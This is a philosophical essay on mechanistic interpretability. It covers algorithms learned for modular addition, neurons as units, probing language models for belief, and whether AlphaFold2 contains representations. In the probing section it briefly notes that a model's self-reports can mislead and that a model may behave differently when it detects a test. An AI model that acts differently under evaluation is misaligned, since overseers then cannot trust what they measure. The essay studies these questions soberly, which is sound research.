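Trained networks place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways of continuing. In the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates of the two points to get a new point on the circle at the angle w(a + b). In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle halfway between their directions, and then doubles the angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the scores for a candidate answer c differ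 by one factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score makes the signal weak when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre. Networks use several circles with different values of w, so a pair that gives a weak signal on one circle can give a strong signal on another.

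The two networks seemed to have learned different algorithms for the same task. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trained networks from the original study, grouping together all the neurons that used the same circle. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc. The Pizza algorithm should produce a disc, whereas the Clock algorithm should produce a ring, which is topologically different because it has a hole. They conclude that the two kinds of network implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock algorithm as first described doesn't arise naturally in practice.

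If they are right, the Clock description was false of the networks people had applied it to, and an experiment showed this without anyone choosing a purpose first. That counts in favour of the causal approach. I'm less sure that the shared disc proves a shared algorithm. It shows that the networks hold the same information in the same shape at one stage, but they could still do different things with that shape afterwards.

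The number of algorithms we count also depends partly on how much detail we ask for. *Modular addition without black-boxes* looks more closely at how the neurons double the angle, a step that the original study had checked only by its results. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a more abstract description, in which Clock and Pizza networks both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, several remainders together can fix a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows down the answer, and the groups together pick it out. On this description, the two kinds of network run one algorithm "despite their low level differences".

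### Whether neurons are the natural units

If networks had natural parts, we could require alignment maps to respect them. Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but for years most researchers thought that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts, so they trained separate models, such as sparse autoencoders, to break a network's activity into cleaner units. Several recent studies suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder units.

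In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, but warns that these figures depend on how we treat weak activations and what we count as one thing.

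*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, gives firmer numbers for another model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its expert layers raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, and written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, as against random text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

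*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical reply, reports tests on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is readable, a person cannot take in an explanation with 286,000 parts. The inneratom-ai team has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

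If neurons turn out to be the right units, that would help a great deal against Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which needs maps that recombine neurons freely. In their experiments, maps that left the neurons as they were generally fit worst. But using neurons as the units would do little about the other problem, because Méloux and colleagues already used neurons and sets of neurons and still found thousands of readings. Even a single neuron can have more than one reading, as in the digit-adding network, where we can describe the hidden neuron as adding or as deciding whether to carry.

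A rule that maps must respect neurons also has a drawback, since it would have excluded the matching-pairs algorithm, which Geiger and his colleagues found only after a rotation. And the old question arises again for single neurons. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the model has to name a program for cracking passwords (John the Ripper) and when it has to name one of the Gospel writers. We can say that the neuron has one job, promoting "John", or that it has two. Tigges and colleagues likewise note that whether a neuron counts as having one meaning can depend on what we take a single concept to be.

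In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper about consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) usefully distinguish three things: the labels an observer assigns, the way a theory divides a system into parts, and the level of detail that the system's own dynamics single out. The neuron studies may show how to divide a network into parts, but they don't determine how to label what those parts do.

### Extracting an explanation or supplying one

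How we interpret these results depends on what we think an explanation of a network is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that trained networks contain explanations and that researchers can extract them. On their view, an explanation can be more or less faithful to what is in the network, and researchers should aim for faithful ones.

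The XOR experiments make it hard to say which explanation that is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that a network may contain several explanations, or that better tests will eliminate most of the candidates. Tests on new inputs do eliminate some, as the failure on unfamiliar names shows. But the XOR network has only four basic inputs, and every surviving description handles all four correctly, so there are hardly any new inputs to try. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would settle the choice either, since it seems odd to reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

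In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), John Zerilli starts from what people need and defends XAI explanations that they can understand, even when these aren't fully faithful to how the network computes its output. If a bank uses a model to reject someone's loan application, a short account of which facts counted against them may be all they can use, and having 45,000 ways to interpret the circuit wouldn't make that account worse.

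I think Zerilli is right about the applicant, but a summary of past decisions isn't enough for an engineer who wants to remove a network's bias against certain applicants. The engineer needs a description that has passed intervention tests on inputs it was not fitted to. If several descriptions pass and all predict the same result for the planned change, the engineer doesn't have to choose between them.

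## Whether models contain representations: language models and AlphaFold2

The swapping tests show whether a network's states play the same causal role as an algorithm's variables, but not whether those states are about anything. Even if a hidden value in the matching-pairs network does everything that B₁ does in the algorithm, a sceptic can doubt that it is about a pair of objects. Philosophers call an internal state that is about something a representation. The state is the vehicle, and what it is about is its content. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) separates a functional sense of "representation", which fits much talk about activation patterns, from a relational sense, in which the pattern must stand in a representational relation to something. It claims that many interpretability projects assume a richer kind of representation than anyone has established.

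Curtis-Trudel has co-written papers on two cases where this matters. One is belief in language models, and the other is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Belief as an internal representation

*Mechanistic Interpretability and Representationalism about Belief*, forthcoming in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, discusses a view it calls representationalist folk mentalism. ("Folk" refers to the states of everyday psychology, such as beliefs and desires.) On this view, to have a belief is to have an internal representation with the right content, and language models have such states or at least robust precursors of them. So a model that believes Lima is in Peru must have a state with that content, and a tendency to write "Peru" after "Lima is in" isn't enough.

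Some philosophers reject the first half of this view. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is just to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. In the example from *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge when they want a beer, and will be surprised to find none. For a dispositionalist, failing to find the right representation inside a model wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs.

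### Probes and interventions

Researchers who look for beliefs inside models mostly start with probes. They give a model sentences like "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Chad", record the numbers that one layer produces for each, and label each recording true or false. They then fit a small classifier to the recordings. A linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of recorded numbers, and w and b come from the fitting. A positive score means "true". The probe never sees the sentences, so if it also labels new ones correctly, the layer must carry information that goes with their truth. Researchers call w a truth direction.

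The model might carry this information without using it. To find out, researchers add a multiple of w to h while the model is running and check whether its answers change. If it starts treating "Lima is in Chad" as true, the direction probably affects what the model does.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) sets out three criteria for a component to represent a property of an input. The component must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the component must be able to misrepresent the property. The third criterion is hard to apply to truth probes. If a probe labels a false sentence "true", the model may have a false belief or the probe may be wrong, and we can't determine which from the training labels.

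The belief paper argues that neither probing nor intervention studies have yet uncovered representations of the required sort in state-of-the-art language models. It concludes that accepting representationalist folk mentalism would be premature, which is a weaker claim than saying it's false, and offers its argument as a roadmap for interpretability research.

Probes can fail on simple variations of the sentences they were trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, found that the methods they tested "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a classifier that was trained on affirmative sentences and did not generalise to negated ones like "Lima is not in Chad". They also cite later work by Bürger and colleagues that suggests an explanation. Models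 seem to have a general truth direction and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Both directions separate true affirmative sentences from false ones, so a probe tested only on those can rely on the wrong direction and still score well. Training on a wider mix of sentences should help, and several later probes have generalised better.

The other difficulty is about content, and more sentences of the same kind won't resolve it. Experts believe most of the true sentences in a training set. As Friedman and Duede point out, a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may therefore have found "widely believed by experts" instead of "true". Interventions don't obviously help, since pushing the model towards "Lima is in Chad" would have the same effect on either reading. This resembles the indeterminacy of computation, except that the choice is between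 contents. Researchers could make progress by using sentences whose classification depends on which content the probe has found, such as popular misconceptions.

The choice of labels affects what probes find even for a board game. Researchers trained a network on sequences of Othello moves without showing it a board, then used probes to recover the position of the pieces. Friedman and Duede note that the results were very different depending on whether the researchers labeled squares as black or white, or as the current player's or the opponent's.

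### How strong the case for belief is

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more optimistic that language models have representations. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories. Roughly, these theories explain a state's content by the information it carries, what causes it, its structure, and what it was selected to do, respectively. The structural condition, for example, is that relations among a model's internal states mirror relations among the things they represent. The 2024 version also includes the condition that the states' capacity to carry information came from some kind of selection, which training might supply.

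This conflicts less with the belief paper than it seems to, because a model could represent an Othello board, or the distance between two cities, without having any state that works as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein think that a mind needs robust dispositions to act as well as representations, and they find the evidence on whether language models have a mind inconclusive.

Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for when an internal state counts as a belief:

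- Accuracy: the state should be right about matters on which we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: states should fit together, so that a model which treats a sentence as true treats its negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should appear across subjects, from geography to chemistry.
- Use: the state should help to produce what the system does.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along probe directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially good for single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They conclude that language models can have beliefs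 according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

These results are the best evidence against the belief paper's negative conclusion, but they don't quite overturn it. A truth direction marks a sentence as true, something like a tick next to it. The representational view also requires a state whose content is what the sentence says, and finding a truth direction doesn't reveal such a state. The moderate coherence score also weakens the case for belief, because a state that marks both a sentence and its negation as true looks more like a reaction to wording than a belief.

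Friedman and Duede also worry that a state could meet all four criteria without being a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. We can tell the two apart by changing the stakes or the setting and checking whether the attitude persists. Beliefs should respond mainly to evidence, whereas the lawyer's acceptance ends with the trial. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this test.

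Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour instead. Researchers would vary the prompts, the available tools and the length of the conversation, and use tests that a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested. In one experiment they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without deciding whether the models believed anything.

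They also give an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects with an electric field, and scientists studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. The scientists learned only by watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals, and when they applied those, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good reason to vary the circumstances, but a weaker reason not to look inside the model. A model's reports about itself can be misleading, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Researchers can also run the same probe while they raise the stakes or add evidence. If the internal state changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would favour belief over acceptance, and behaviour alone might not have revealed this difference.

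### The no miracles argument for AI

The argument that AlphaFold2 contains representations starts from the model's success. The no miracles argument for scientific realism is that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. Its best-known version comes from Hilary Putnam, who also devised the argument about the rock. Rowbottom and colleagues ask whether the same reasoning applies to AI systems that make successful predictions in science.

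They first have to avoid the well-known mistake of inferring that a successful theory is probably true without considering how common true theories are. Suppose that 90% of approximately true theories succeed and only 10% of the others do. If only one theory in a thousand is approximately true, then fewer than 1% of the successful ones are. An anti-realist won't grant that approximately true theories are common to begin with.

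The repaired argument therefore includes the rate at which theories in a field succeed, which we can at least try to find out. The AI version has the same form. Let A be an AI system used for prediction in science, and let F be the observed success rate of such systems.

1. Given F, A is very likely to succeed if it accurately represents what it makes predictions about.
2. Given F, A is unlikely to succeed if it does not.
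3. So, given F and the fact that A succeeds, A probably represents its target accurately.

To see how F helps, write h for the probability in the first premise, l for the one in the second, and s for the overall rate of success. The share of systems that are accurate is then

p = (s − l) / (h − l)

and the probability that a successful system is accurate is hp/s. Rowbottom and colleagues illustrate the version for theories with h = 0.9, l = 0.1 and s = 0.3. This makes p = 0.25, and the probability comes out at 0.75. So the argument can work even if most theories fail.

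The result depends heavily on the second premise. Raising l from 0.1 to 0.25, with the other numbers unchanged, lowers the probability from 75% to about 23%. Anyone who thinks networks often predict well by exploiting accidental patterns in their data will want a higher l. The right value of s is also unclear, because it depends on whether we count all the models that researchers train and discard. Rowbottom and colleagues don't estimate these values for AlphaFold2, and they claim only that the argument is as good as the standard one, not that it is sound.

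### AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and predicts its three-dimensional structure. At CASP14, the 2020 round of the field's main competition, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A component called the Evoformer first produces a hypothesis about the structure as two matrices. One contains information about evolutionarily related sequences, and the other about the likely shape. A second component turns the hypothesis into a structure and refines it step by step. The designers call the matrices "representations", but that doesn't establish whether they are about anything.

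One objection is that AlphaFold2 contains no sentences, so nothing in it could be true. Rowbottom and colleagues answer by replacing truth with accuracy, which a map can have without being a sentence. Some philosophers, such as Ronald Giere, think that a scientific model represents something only because scientists intend it to. Giere argues that any model resembles many things in many ways, so someone has to choose which resemblances count. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that the model only needs to be about its target, and that the naturalistic theories of content explain aboutness without appealing to anyone's intentions.

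They also argue that it doesn't matter that we can't find a separate theory inside AlphaFold2. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence, he used Newton's law of gravitation together with a model of the solar system, various approximations and the Titius–Bode law about the spacing of planets, which isn't even approximately true in general. The credit for his success belongs to all of these taken together.

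Rowbottom and colleagues reject the alternative explanation that AlphaFold2 predicts well because its designers trained it to. They argue that training explains how we came to have a successful system, but not what makes it successful now. A copy that popped into existence on a server, with no history at all, would predict just as well.

This reply creates a problem for their own conclusion. On a teleosemantic theory, a state's content comes from its history of selection, so the copy's states would not be about anything, even though the copy would be just as successful. If that theory is right, success can't show that a system's states are about proteins, though it may still show that their structure matches proteins well.

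Their support for the second premise has a related gap. They ask us to imagine an AlphaFold2 that systematically misrepresents proteins, for example by breaking geometrical rules. Such a system would do badly, but the premise also covers a system that represents nothing. To rule that out, they have to rely on their separate argument that AlphaFold2's states have content.

### Quasi-representations

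In the talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, one of the paper's authors later gave two reasons to question whether the AI argument was as plausible as the traditional one. He proposed a new version, which concludes only that a successful system contains what he called quasi-representations. A quasi-representation is something that would count as a representation if it were also about something. Curtis-Trudel and his co-authors develop this version in *Explaining AI's successes* (2026).

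They think this argument is more plausible because its conclusion is weaker. Its second premise also seems easier to accept. Some people might think that AlphaFold2 succeeds because its states match the structure of proteins, but that those states aren't about proteins. For them, AlphaFold2 is a counterexample to the old premise, since it succeeds without representing. But it supports the new premise, as does the copy that popped into existence.

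The authors add that both anti-realists and selective realists, who believe only certain parts of successful theories, could accept quasi-representations, because the notion can be understood thinly. But a notion that is too thin would explain nothing. Sutter and colleagues were able to match an algorithm perfectly to untrained language models by using a flexible enough map. If such a match were enough for a quasi-representation, failed systems would have quasi-representations too. *Explaining AI's successes* includes a defence against the charges of triviality and underspecification. A good defence would presumably have to restrict which matches count, as with alignment maps.

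The new paper's example is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, found that a conventional physics-based model still consistently beat GraphCast and other AI models at forecasting record-breaking weather. This suggests that GraphCast's success is evidence of accurate quasi-representations only for conditions similar to those it learned from. It doesn't refute the argument, since Newton's theory also fails outside a certain range and realists still call it approximately true.

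### An objection from scientific practice

Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, gives a reason to resist the no miracles argument, though the paper doesn't discuss it. Scientists usually learn from a model by treating its parts as standing for parts of the world and reasoning from one to the other. With a generic network, they only read off the prediction. Kieval concludes that such a network falls short of being a scientific representation, however accurate it is. AlphaFold2 fares better because its designers built in knowledge about proteins. For example, its estimated distances between amino acids have to obey the triangle inequality, by which no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Kieval thinks constraints like this give scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust that the network has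 learned real structure.

This is partly a disagreement about words. Kieval asks whether scientists can use the network as a representation, and Rowbottom and colleagues ask whether it contains states that represent for the network itself. But Kieval's point about constraints bears on their argument. If we have reasons besides its success to think that AlphaFold2 learned the right structure, we should be less confident about a generic network with an equally good record.

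In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that deep learning systems often understand a property of their target, in the sense that they contain an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. But Freeborn also describes this understanding as "symbolically misaligned" with the target. So researchers might be right that a network contains an accurate model and still find no part of it that corresponds to a familiar concept.

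### Whether the two cases fit together

Curtis-Trudel's papers defend hidden representations, or something close to them, in AlphaFold2, and deny that anyone has found the right ones in language models. The two positions seem consistent, although this is an inference from the papers, not an argument they make. The no miracles argument is meant to show that AlphaFold2 contains something accurate, but it doesn't identify what that is or where. The belief paper is about what researchers have located in language models so far.

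The move to quasi-representations makes the positions easier to combine, but it also means that the argument from success can't rescue the belief view. Even if a language model's good answers show that it contains accurate quasi-representations, they don't show that it has beliefs, because beliefs need content and calling the model's states quasi-representations leaves open whether they have any.

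Language models have a further problem that AlphaFold2 doesn't. AlphaFold2's task makes it fairly clear what its states would have to match, because we can compare its output with the measured structure of a protein. A language model first learns to predict text. If many people write that we use only 10% of our brains, a model that predicts their writing well has to keep track of the myth, whether or not it also keeps track of the facts. Its success would then be evidence that it has an accurate model of what people write, and evidence that it has an accurate model of the world only so far as that helps it predict the text. Later training that rewards correct answers should narrow the gap between the two, but the model's states could still represent either what is true or what the graders accept.

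The difference between quasi-representations and representations may matter less for explainable AI. Rowbottom and colleagues suggest that in science, explainable AI methods should uncover the representations a system actually uses. A researcher could train a probe to read the distance between two amino acids from AlphaFold2's internal values, change those values, and check whether the predicted structure changes to match. The result would be the same whether or not the values are about the distance. Rowbottom and colleagues accept that we can in principle give a complete causal account of how a system gets from inputs to outputs without mentioning content. They think we need content to explain how the system interacts with its environment, which here means why AlphaFold2's predictions fit real proteins.
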